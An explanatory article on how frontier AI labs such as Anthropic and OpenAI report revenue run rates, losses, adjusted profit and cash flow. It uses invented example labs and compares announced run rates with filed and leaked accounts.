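# Revenue run rate, losses and the path to profit at frontier AI labs

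## What do a frontier AI lab's accounts measure?

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both sell access to their models and spend very large sums on compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs them. When a lab announces how big its business has become, it usually gives an annualised revenue run rate, which is its sales over a recent short period multiplied up to a full year. The run rate leaves out costs, so readers need the lab's accounts to find out whether it makes money or is running short of cash. Those accounts contain several measures of profit, and one can show a profit in the same year that another shows a loss.

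Before 2026, outsiders could read almost no accounts from frontier AI labs. That June, Zitron (2026) published figures from OpenAI's leaked audited statements in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. In October, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company registers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) noted in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the filing gave outsiders their first audited annual accounts for Anthropic.

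### What a lab sells and what it pays for

Most people deal with a lab through a subscription, a fixed monthly or yearly fee for using a chatbot or coding tool. Businesses that build a model into their own software usually pay by use, measured in tokens, which are small pieces of text or other data that the model processes. Most of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from token use and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The mix affects sales forecasts because metered customers, unlike subscribers, pay less in months when they use the model less.

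Labs also sell through cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their cloud customers, and according to Strauss and O'Reilly, more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes this way. A lab with many free users could also earn money from advertising. MediaPost noted in *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* that Anthropic was not building an advertising network when it filed its draft registration.

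Compute is a frontier lab's largest cost. It is used for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, and for training new models and the experiments that precede them. Inference costs grow with use, while training costs come before the sales they are meant to produce and don't depend on how well the model sells. Strauss and O'Reilly wrote that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which fixes much of its bill in the short run, even for inference. The rest of a lab's spending goes mainly on staff, whom it pays partly in shares, and on marketing.

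A lab's accounts can split a single supplier's bills across several cost headings. Zitron reported that OpenAI recorded its 2025 payments to Microsoft under all four of its cost headings, with the largest share under research and development and the next largest under cost of revenue.

### One invented lab, from sales to cash

Suppose a lab collects $12 billion from customers in a year. Of that, $10 billion pays for services it delivers during the year, and $2 billion is for annual plans and usage credits that customers will use up the year after. The lab's costs come to $12 billion:

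- $4 billion to serve paying customers
- $3 billion of compute for training and experiments
- $3 billion for research staff
- $1.5 billion for sales and marketing, a third of which is the cost of answering free users
- $0.5 billion for administration

Of the pay in those figures, $3 billion takes the form of shares.

**Recognised revenue** at the example lab is $10 billion. Under GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles, the rules US companies follow in audited accounts), a company counts revenue as it delivers the service, regardless of when the customer pays. A customer who pays $240 on 1 October for a year of access adds $60 to that calendar year's revenue and $180 to the next. The lab records the $2 billion it has collected early as deferred revenue, an obligation to customers on its balance sheet.

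**Cost of revenue** is the direct cost of delivering what the lab sold, mainly inference for paying customers. Here it is $4 billion, which leaves a gross profit of $6 billion and a **gross margin** of 60%. The margin depends on how the lab classifies certain costs. If it moved the $0.5 billion it spends on free users from marketing to cost of revenue, its gross margin would drop to 55% with no change in the business. Anthropic's filing lists $8.945 billion of "compute and infrastructure" expense for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Calculating a gross margin from a total like that would require knowing how much was spent on serving customers and how much on training.

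**Operating profit or loss** is revenue minus all running costs. The example lab has $10 billion of revenue and $12 billion of costs, so it makes an operating loss of $2 billion. It earns $6 billion on what it sells and spends the same amount on research. Without the research, it would have made an operating profit of $4 billion, though perhaps not for long, since customers can move to a rival with a better model.

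**Adjusted operating profit** is the operating result after the company removes items it chooses, usually share-based pay. Adding back $3 billion of this pay turns the example lab's $2 billion loss into a $1 billion adjusted profit. The adjustment is reasonable in that the lab issued shares rather than paying cash. But the staff did the work, existing owners now hold a smaller part of the company, and the lab would have to offer more cash if the shares became less attractive to staff. GAAP does not define the measure, so two labs may remove different items. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) explains that Anthropic's version excludes share-based pay and charges for matching employees' charitable donations. It still includes the expensive short-term compute that the company blamed for much of that quarter's operating loss.

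**Net profit or loss** is what remains after interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. For a young lab, those changes can be much larger than everything else. Say investors have lent the example lab money through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. The lab's valuation rises during the year, and the shares it owes these investors become worth $8.5 billion more. Accounting rules treat the increase as a loss, as Strauss and O'Reilly explained in Anthropic's case, although no cash leaves the company. With $0.5 billion of interest income and no tax, the lab ends the year with a net loss of $10 billion.

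An accurate net loss figure can also cover either the whole group or only the part attributable to the company. A group's accounts include businesses that other investors partly own, and accountants assign those investors a share of the loss. For 2025, Zitron's article gives OpenAI's net loss as about $60 billion for the whole group and $38.5 billion for the part attributable to the company.

**Operating cash flow** is the cash a company receives in the ordinary course of business minus the cash it pays out. The example lab received $12 billion from customers and $0.5 billion in interest. Its costs were $12 billion, but $3 billion of that was paid in shares and $0.5 billion was depreciation, the yearly portion of the price of servers it had bought earlier. It therefore paid out $8.5 billion in cash, and its operating cash flow was $4 billion. **Free cash flow** is operating cash flow minus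 spending on equipment and buildings. The lab bought $1 billion of servers, so its free cash flow was $3 billion.

So in one year this lab has a healthy gross margin, an operating loss, an adjusted profit, a net loss as large as its revenue, and more cash than it started with. Customers prepaid $2 billion of that cash for services the lab still has to deliver. If they use up their credits in the second year and nobody prepays again, the lab can have the same revenue and costs as in the first year and still burn cash. **Cash burn** is the amount by which cash paid out exceeds cash taken in, before any new funding.

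Buying equipment also affects profit and cash differently. Suppose that in the first year the lab replaces $2 billion of rented training capacity with servers that cost $5 billion and last five years. It saves $2 billion of rent and records $1 billion of depreciation, so its operating loss halves, but it has paid $5 billion in cash for the servers. The table compares both variations with the original year. In the second year the notes have converted into shares, so the lab no longer records a charge for their rising value.

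| $ billion | First year | First year, buying servers | Second year, no new prepayments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recognised revenue | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of revenue | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gross profit | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Research, marketing, administration | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Operating result | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Adjusted operating result | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Net result | −10 | −9 | −1.5 |
| Operating cash flow | 4 | 6 | 0 |
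| Equipment and buildings | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Free cash flow | 3 | 0 | −1 |

Between the first year and the second, the net loss shrinks by 85% while free cash flow goes from positive to negative.

The example of bought servers is becoming more relevant to real labs. Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the expense as capacity became available. Strauss and O'Reilly wrote that it is now increasingly leasing equipment directly, which is accounted for more like an investment. If a lease counts as a finance lease under GAAP, the company reports principal repayments as financing, outside both operating cash flow and the usual calculation of free cash flow. A lab with such leases can therefore report good free cash flow while spending heavily on hardware.

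Anthropic's first half of 2026 looked much like the example lab's first year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported an operating loss of $693 million for those six months. For the same period, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gave a net loss of about $80 billion, an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion and free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Commentators using different lines of the accounts drew opposite conclusions from the filings. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called the company profitable and cited its cash flow. Five days later, with third-quarter results added, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) described profit as "still elusive" and cited the net loss.

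### How far to trust a figure

The best evidence is a set of audited annual accounts in a public filing. An outside accounting firm has tested the company's records and given an opinion on whether the statements fairly present its finances under GAAP, and investors can sue over serious misstatements in a registration document. The SEC's role is limited. It declared Anthropic's registration effective on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), but the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

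OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 are nearly as good for the lines that have been reported. The Financial Times independently verified the documents, but the public can see only the figures a journalist selected, not the notes in which a company explains how it classified its costs. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, treats the figures as "reported, not filed", which seems right.

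Unaudited quarterly figures in a filing follow the same accounting rules as audited ones and also carry legal liability, but no auditor has given an opinion on them. All of Anthropic's 2026 results are unaudited quarterly figures, so the most common comparison, between its 2025 and 2026 results, is between audited and unaudited numbers.

Company announcements are weaker evidence. A lab publishes the number under its own name, but it chooses which measure to report and when. Anthropic gave run rates of $14 billion and then $47 billion when it raised money in February and May 2026, and the investment site Augment notes in *Anthropic's S-1* that companies define the term differently. Press reports based on unnamed sources are weaker still. When one such source put Anthropic's run rate above $65 billion, The Next Web, in *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says*, advised readers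 to treat the number cautiously because it reflected the strongest recent month and came out before a share sale. Outside estimates, such as the research firm Sacra's run rates for private companies, need at least as much caution.

Judging by Anthropic's filings, leaked revenue figures are probably a fair guide to actual revenue, and leaked profit figures are probably much less reliable. In October, the press reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, figures that Mowshowitz repeated. The filed figures were $17.0 billion and 15%. For the second quarter, Augment cited a reported company projection of $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit. Actual revenue was 6% higher, and operating profit, at $974 million, was 74% higher. Two quarters from one company are thin evidence, and a projection made in good faith can still miss.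 But larger errors in profit are unsurprising, because profit is a small difference between two large numbers. In the second quarter, a 5% error in Anthropic's costs would have moved its operating profit by more than half.

The labs offer different kinds of this evidence. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that Anthropic had never filed periodic reports with the SEC before its S-1. As a listed company, it must now publish results every quarter and audited accounts every year. OpenAI's audited record stops at December 2025, and outsiders have to follow its 2026 finances through announcements and press reports. OpenAI had also filed to go public by June 2026, but as of October its listing was expected in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, went public in June 2026. Like Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet,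 it files audited accounts for the whole group, of which the AI lab is only one part.

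## How is annualised revenue run rate computed?

Labs usually compute a run rate by multiplying about a month of sales to get a yearly figure. No rule fixes the period or the multiplier, and for companies growing as fast as Anthropic and OpenAI, the choice can change the result by billions of dollars.

### From signed contracts to metered use

The habit of quoting a yearly figure comes from subscription software, which customers rent for a fixed fee, often under contracts of a year or more. Companies that sell it track annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the contracts in force on a given day. A company with 1,000 customers who each pay $12,000 a year has ARR of $12 million. One-off fees, such as installation charges, don't count. ARR changes only when customers join, leave or switch plans. Because the contracts oblige customers to pay, ARR is a fairly good guide to the next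 year's sales as long as most customers renew.

Metered customers have usually made no such promise. Suppose a start-up buys $1 million of tokens from a lab in March. That adds $12 million to the lab's run rate, which is based on current purchases, even though the start-up could move to a rival in April and owe nothing more. If the start-up had signed a contract to spend at least $3 million a year, ARR in its original sense would include $3 million, because it counts what customers have agreed to buy.

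People who write about AI labs often ignore the difference between annual recurring revenue (ARR) and run rate. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, gave a figure of almost $70 billion for OpenAI and called it both "annual recurring revenue" and an "annualized revenue run rate". In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes explained that Anthropic's $65 billion run rate was its current sales annualised, then called it ARR.

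The loose usage matters because not every company annualises recent sales. Dong (董), in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, an article on a Chinese financial news site about a Bloomberg report, wrote that a company can extrapolate from a month or a quarter, or add up the value of its contracts for the next 12 months. Augment mentions a variant in which companies annualise recent bookings, meaning newly signed orders. This can greatly inflate the figure. Suppose a customer signs a one-year order for $120 million in March and uses $10 million of it each month. Adding up contracts or multiplying a month of sales by 12 gives $120 million, but multiplying March's bookings by 12 gives $1.44 billion.

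### The formulas in use

The two simplest formulas are:

- run rate = sales in the latest month × 12
- run rate = sales in the latest quarter × 4

Anyone can apply the quarterly formula to published accounts. The monthly one requires monthly sales figures, which labs rarely publish.

Anthropic uses a two-part formula:

- run rate = (usage sales in the last 28 days × 13) + (monthly subscription fees × 12)

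The formula first became public through a leak. On 29 May 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that companies typically multiply their most recent month's revenue by 12. Two days later he quoted the two-part method from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews. He identified her source only as "a person familiar with the matter".

Anthropic's stock-market filing confirms her account. According to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026), the second amendment to the S-1, dated 10 November, defines run-rate revenue with the same two parts and multipliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) also describes a rolling 28-day window for usage and one month for subscriptions. This suggests that Anthropic used the same formula in May and November, so its announcements from those months are probably comparable.

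It makes sense to treat subscriptions separately. A subscriber pays the same fee in February as in March, so 12 is the right multiplier, but metered sales accumulate daily and are higher in longer months. A 28-day window also contains exactly four of each day of the week, whereas a calendar month can have 20 to 23 weekdays. That probably matters for a company whose customers use its models mostly at work.

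According to Ehsan, Anthropic says that its run-rate revenue is not a substitute for GAAP revenue or a forecast, and that it can fluctuate with usage over holidays. The figure can also include charges to customers Anthropic later finds have broken its usage policies. Anthropic also warns that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. EconoTimes adds that the figure relies on internal data that no outside party has verified, and that actual revenue may differ materially.

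OpenAI has no public filing that defines its run rate, and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) and Fortune (2026) cautioned that OpenAI and Anthropic might not calculate theirs the same way. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue "for September" was almost $50 billion, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. The wording suggests one month's sales multiplied by 12, which would put September at a little over $4 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* would then leave almost $6 billion for July and August together, which is plausible for a company whose sales were rising quickly. But these are rounded figures from unnamed sources, and they would also fit a run rate based on a week or two of sales.

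### One lab under three formulas

Take an invented lab with metered sales and subscriptions, and suppose its metered sales run at a steady daily rate within each month.

| $ million | January (31 days) | February (28 days) | March (31 days) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Metered sales per day | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Metered sales in the month | 620 | 700 | 930 |
| Subscription fees | 200 | 220 | 240 |
| Total | 820 | 920 | 1,170 |

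At the end of March, the lab could announce any of three run rates:

- Latest month × 12: $1,170 million × 12 = $14.04 billion
- Latest quarter × 4: $2,910 million × 4 = $11.64 billion
- Two-part method: ($30 million × 28 days × 13) + ($240 million × 12) = $10.92 billion + $2.88 billion = $13.80 billion

The quarterly figure is the lowest because it includes January and February, when the lab's sales were lower. For a lab with steady sales, the three results would be close together. If sales were falling, the quarterly figure would be the highest.

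The monthly result is $240 million higher than the two-part result only because the formulas cover different numbers of days. The two-part formula multiplies 28 days of metered sales by 13, which covers 364 days, one short of a year. The monthly formula multiplies a 31-day month by 12, which covers 372 days, so it counts eight more days of metered sales at $30 million each. With a 30-day month, it covers 360 days. With a 28-day February, it covers only 336 and leaves out about 8% of a year's metered sales.

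These errors are small in most months, but they can distort growth from one month to the next. Under the monthly formula, the invented lab's run rate rises 27% from February to March, from $11.04 billion to $14.04 billion. Under the two-part method, it rises 18%, from $11.74 billion to $13.80 billion, which is very close to the true change in the lab's daily pace. A lab with no growth in metered sales would appear to grow by almost 11% between those two months under the monthly formula.

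A single large customer can affect run rate more than the calendar does. Suppose one customer forgets to set a spending limit, runs up an extra $100 million of usage in the last four weeks of March, and then fixes the mistake.

| $ billion | Without the extra order | With the extra order | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Latest month × 12 | 14.04 | 15.24 | 1.20 |
| Latest quarter × 4 | 11.64 | 12.04 | 0.40 |
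| Two-part method | 13.80 | 15.10 | 1.30 |

The one-time order brings in $0.1 billion. The two-part method adds $1.3 billion to run rate, the largest increase of the three methods, because it has the largest multiplier. Four weeks later, the order drops out of the window and run rate falls by the same $1.3 billion.

Something like this may have happened to Anthropic. Willison repeated an Axios anecdote in which a consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. Willison multiplied that by 12 to get an extra $6 billion of run rate. If all of it was metered use within 28 days, Anthropic's formula would give $6.5 billion, about 14% of the $47 billion the company announced that May. The story is anonymous, and the spending may not have fallen in the period used for that announcement.

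Seasonal sales cause the same problem. In December 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the run rate of ChatGPT's advertising business at $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). It had been $2 billion before the holiday period. Advertisers spend heavily that week because shoppers do, so the higher figure is a poor guide to the business's annual revenue.

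### The run rates announced since 2025

The starting figure of $4 billion for July 2025 comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Anthropic published the figures from the end of 2025 to May 2026 in announcements that Willison collected, including the two fundraising announcements and one from April about a partnership with Google and Broadcom. Axios took the July 2026 figure from Bloomberg, and Ehsan calculated the one for 30 September. Anthropic gave the October figure in its S-1, after leaving it blank in the previous amendment.

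OpenAI's series has fewer points and weaker sources. Friar wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI's ARR had passed $20 billion in 2025. The August figure comes from a message that co-founder Greg Brockman shared with staff, according to Axios, and the September figure comes from Reuters' unnamed source. The figure for the end of November comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

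| Date | Anthropic, $ billion | OpenAI, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| July 2025 | 4 | – |
| End of 2025 | about 9 | over 20 |
| 12 February 2026 | 14 | – |
| 6 April 2026 | over 30 | – |
| May 2026 | over 47 | – |
| End of July 2026 | over 65 | – |
| Mid-August 2026 | – | 40 |
| September 2026 | about 71 | almost 50 |
| 31 October 2026 | about 81 | – |
| End of November 2026 | – | about 50 |

Anthropic's run rate more than doubled in the 53 days between the February and April announcements. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had told investors that its run rate would pass $50 billion by the end of July, but it reached at least $65 billion. Growth then seems to have slowed to 4% or 5% a month in August and September before rising to about 14% in October.

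The October jump deserves some caution because it depends on Ehsan's estimate for September; Anthropic's filing gives only the October figure. If his estimate follows Anthropic's formula, month length can't explain the difference, since both windows have 28 days. Labor Day was one of the September window's 20 weekdays, and lower use at American offices that day might account for a few percentage points. One month of data is too little to tell whether the rest is lasting growth or a temporary burst of use.

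The $81 billion run rate implies that Anthropic sold about $6.2 billion in 28 days if all its revenue came from metered use, or $6.75 billion in a month if it all came from subscriptions. Since metered use makes up most of its revenue, the true figure is probably in the lower half of that range.

OpenAI's September figure shows how unreliable press reports can be. On 29 September, Mills reported that the run rate had risen by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, to almost $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The error may not have been the press's alone, since The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) says OpenAI itself had indicated $70 billion for September. Dong relayed a Bloomberg report that the company expected to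 come close to $70 billion by the end of the year, so someone may have mistaken a target for a result. The labs also differ in how they treat sales through cloud companies, which makes their run rates harder to compare.

The $70 billion target now looks out of reach. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, so it would have to grow by 40% in December.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, thinks people focus far too much on such numbers. Dong quotes him comparing the focus on ARR to studying a kindergarten pupil's report card. He thinks it matters more how much the two companies need to sell to cover their spending and justify valuations of more than $1 trillion. That priority seems right, but outsiders have few other regular indicators of how OpenAI's business is doing, and a run rate computed the same way each time is at least a reasonable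 guide to whether sales are growing.

### What the rules require

Neither GAAP nor the international accounting standards that most other large economies use define run rate or ARR, and US securities law sets no formula for them. A company can use its own formula for a run rate in a filing, subject to rules on what it must tell investors about it.

Those rules depend on the type of measure. The SEC requires a company that reports a "non-GAAP financial measure", such as adjusted operating profit, to show the closest GAAP figure at least as prominently and list the adjustments between the two. Companies generally present ARR and run rate as operating metrics, like customer numbers, which don't need this reconciliation. As a result, readers usually can't trace a run rate back to the accounts.

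In guidance published in January 2020, the SEC expects a company that discusses its results using an operating metric to define the metric clearly, explain how it is calculated, and say why it is useful to investors and how managers use it. The company should also consider whether investors need to know about the estimates or assumptions behind the number. If it later changes the method, it should consider disclosing the change, the reasons for it and the effect on the figures. Anthropic's published formula and its warnings about holidays and unverified data are the sort of disclosure the guidance describes.

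Run rate is not part of the financial statements, so defining it in the filing doesn't make it audited. Investors can still sue if the figure is materially false or if omissions make a true figure misleading, as they can with other statements in a registration document. US law gives listed companies special protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, provided they include suitable warnings, but this doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic's statement that the figure is not a forecast therefore has some legal value.

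Far fewer rules applied to the run rates that Anthropic announced before it filed. The SEC's guidance on metrics covers companies that report to it, and a private company can publish a run rate without defining it. The law against securities fraud does apply to private share sales. Willison relied on it when he argued that people should believe the $47 billion, since lying about it to investors who had just put in $65 billion would have been fraud. His argument is a good reason to think that Anthropic didn't invent the figure. It gives less assurance about the choice of formula or date, because a company can pick a flattering period without saying anything false.

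## How far does run rate differ from recognised revenue?

On 31 October 2026 Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion, but the company had recognised only $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Most of the difference comes from the company's growth during the year.

### The gap that growth creates

Suppose a lab's sales grow by a fraction g every month, and call the latest month's sales S. The run rate is 12 × S. Sales were S/(1+g) one month earlier, S/(1+g)² two months earlier, and so on back to S/(1+g)^11. These twelve amounts form a geometric series, which adds up to:

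- past twelve months' revenue = S × (1 − (1+g)^−12) ÷ (1 − 1/(1+g))

Dividing the run rate by this sum removes S and leaves a ratio that depends only on growth:

- run rate ÷ past twelve months' revenue = 12 × (1 − 1/(1+g)) ÷ (1 − (1+g)^−12)

If a lab's sales grow 10% a month and reach $100 million in the latest month, its run rate is $1.2 billion. Eleven months earlier it sold $35 million, and its sales for the year total $750 million, so its run rate is 1.6 times what it sold that year.

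Run rate reflects the current pace of sales, while recognised revenue for the past year reflects the average pace over that year. The middle of that year was five or six months ago, so run rate exceeds recognised revenue by roughly five months' worth of growth. The gap is about 11% for a firm growing 2% a month, but it can exceed 100% at the speed frontier labs have been growing.

The same arithmetic works forwards. If growth continues, the next twelve months will bring in more than the run rate.

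| Monthly growth | Monthly sales after a year | Run rate ÷ past 12 months' revenue | Next 12 months' revenue ÷ run rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −5% | 0.5 times | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0% | unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 1.8 times | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 3.1 times | 1.60 | 1.96 |
| 20% | 8.9 times | 2.25 | 3.96 |

Using a run rate as a forecast means assuming that sales will stay at their current level. The forecast will be too low if the lab keeps growing and too high if its sales are shrinking.

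### Anthropic's run rates against its accounts

Anthropic's announcements can be checked against its filings. The recognised revenue in the table comes from the S-1 figures given by Rijo and by Sacra's *Anthropic*. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is the full year's $4.585 billion minus the first nine months' $2.545 billion.

| Quarter | Recognised revenue, $ billion | Growth on previous quarter | Quarter × 4, $ billion | Run rates near that time, $ billion |
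|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 76% | 5.5 | 4 (July) |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 48% | 8.2 | about 9 (end of December) |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 132% | 18.9 | 14 (12 February), over 30 (6 April) |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 144% | 46.2 | over 47 (May), over 50 (1 June) |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 47% | 67.8 | over 65 (end of July), about 71 (30 September) |

A quarter's recognised revenue multiplied by four roughly matches the pace of sales in the middle of that quarter, so it should fall between the run rates at the quarter's start and end. It does in the first and third quarters of 2026, though the first-quarter range was very wide because the run rate more than tripled between the end of December and early April.

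A stricter test is to draw a smooth curve through the announced run rates, convert it to daily sales and add those up for each quarter. This gives roughly $4.7 billion, $12 billion and $17 billion for the first three quarters of 2026, compared with the $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion that Anthropic recognised. The match is less exact than it looks, because several of the run rates are given as "over" a round number and the September one is Ehsan's estimate. Still, it suggests Anthropic's run rates matched its actual sales to within a few percent. The third-quarter accounts also support the $65 billion figure for July, which had come from an unnamed source.

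Comparing run rates with a full year of revenue gives a much larger gap:

| Date | Run rate, $ billion | Revenue in the 12 months to quarter-end, $ billion | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| End of 2025 | about 9 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Early April 2026 | over 30 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| End of September 2026 | about 71 | 35.3 | 2.0 |

Under the formula, a ratio of run rate to trailing twelve-month revenue of 3.4 requires steady growth of about 38% a month, and a ratio of 2.0 requires about 16%. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September, or 23% a month on average, which would give a ratio of about 2.4. The actual ratio was lower because much of the growth came in the spring, so the twelve-month total to September already included several months of high sales.

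October's run rate of $81 billion is also 2.4 times the recognised revenue of $33.2 billion, but the recognised figure covers only nine months. Adding the last quarter of 2025 raises it only to $35.3 billion, because Anthropic was much smaller then. If the company sells at October's pace until the end of December, it will recognise about $54 billion for 2026. It would need to keep up that pace until the following October to recognise $81 billion in a year.

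### OpenAI's run rates against its accounts

OpenAI's leaked audited accounts put its 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, while its finance chief said annualised revenue had passed $20 billion that year. The second figure is just over 1.5 times the first, the ratio the formula gives for growth of about 9% a month.

For 2026 the evidence comes from press reports. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives revenue of $6.7 billion for the second quarter, up 18%, and $10 billion for the third, which implies about $5.7 billion in the first. Multiplied by four, the quarterly figures come to about $23 billion, $27 billion and $40 billion. The last matches the $40 billion run rate that OpenAI's co-founder gave staff in mid-August, halfway through the third quarter. OpenAI's run rates therefore seem to fit its revenue about as well as Anthropic's do, though the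 figures are fewer and rougher.

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI had a run rate of almost $50 billion and revenue of about $22 billion for the year so far. Its revenue for the last quarter of 2025 was perhaps $5 billion, judging from its run rate at the end of that year. That would bring its revenue over the twelve months to September to about $27 billion, and its run rate would be 1.8 times that amount.

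### Too high for one year, too low for the next

Anthropic's run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 was about twice its sales that year, which fits the usual criticism that run rates make a company look bigger than it is. But it was far too low as a guide to 2026 revenue. Anthropic had probably recognised $9 billion by the middle of May 2026, and $54 billion for the full year would be six times the run rate.

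OpenAI's year-end run rate of $20 billion was also too low as a guide to 2026 revenue, but by less. If its sales stay at an annual rate of about $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026, it will recognise roughly $35 billion for the year, about 1.7 times the year-end figure.

By these two run rates, OpenAI was more than twice Anthropic's size at the start of 2026, but it is on course to finish the year with about a third less revenue than Anthropic. The exact gap is uncertain because the labs count sales through cloud partners differently, but accounting alone can't explain a reversal this large. A run rate doesn't measure growth, which mattered more in 2026 than the starting point.

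### What could make the pace drop

A run rate assumes that customers will keep buying at the pace of the past few weeks, but most of Anthropic's customers have not committed to keep buying. Usage fees made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign non-cancellable, multi-year deals with a minimum spend. Its contracted but unrecognised revenue rose from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September. The September total equals about two months of sales at October's pace, and some of it is for later years.

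Reliance on a few large customers adds to the risk. According to Sacra, the five largest brought in about 25% of revenue over the nine months and 21% in the third quarter, so by then they were spending at an average rate of almost $3 billion a year each. Some big buyers also have reason to leave, because Anthropic now sells products that compete with theirs. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the legal market.

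Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of revenue in the nine months, or about $2 billion. That money is in both recognised revenue and the run rate, so it doesn't widen the gap between them. But Anthropic may have to turn these customers away, so their spending is a poor basis for a projection.

Offices use AI less when staff are on holiday, and a run rate based on a 28-day window makes the dip look lasting. If Anthropic's metered use halved for one week out of four, its metered sales for the window would fall by an eighth, and an $81 billion run rate would drop by about $8 billion, then recover a few weeks later. A run rate taken at the end of December is therefore especially likely to be too low.

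It is harder to tell whether whole quarters follow a seasonal pattern, because the evidence covers only two summers and Anthropic is changing quickly. Mowshowitz mentions claims that summer holidays reduce usage in the third quarter. Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter of both 2025 and 2026, but in 2025 it slowed further in the fourth quarter, when any summer effect should have reversed.

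If a lab cuts its token prices by 20%, customers must use 25% more tokens to keep its metered revenue the same. A run rate calculated before the cut is based on the old price for a full year. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, assuming the lower prices attracted no extra usage. They probably did attract some, because cheaper tokens make more tasks worth doing. Dina cites a Bloomberg report that gave "aggressive price cuts" as one reason for the recovery in OpenAI's revenue.

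More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). The company may have to keep releasing better models just to hold its sales. Or customers may switch to the newest version but would have kept paying for the old one. Both explanations are probably partly true, since customers who would stay without an upgrade have a reason to leave when a rival releases a new model.

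Credits, refunds and prepayments can make run rate differ from recognised revenue even when sales are steady. Suppose a customer uses $10 million of tokens in a month at list price, covers $2 million with free promotional credits and later gets $1 million back after an outage. Under GAAP, the lab can count only the $7 million it expects to keep, and it must estimate likely refunds in advance. Multiplying list-price usage by 12 gives $120 million, while multiplying recognised revenue by 12 gives $84 million. A lab could also inflate its run rate by counting prepaid credits as soon as the customer buys them.

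At Anthropic, these items are probably small compared with the effect of growth. If they were large, its run rates would not add up so closely to its recognised revenue.

### Evidence that the revenue will last

Anthropic reported in its filings that its net revenue retention was approximately 900% on 30 September 2026. Companies usually calculate this measure by dividing what their customers from a year ago pay now by what those same customers paid then, so 100% means that the group's total spending hasn't changed. In June, the private-company research firm PitchBook (2026) had estimated Anthropic's figure at 140%, with an upper limit of 170%.

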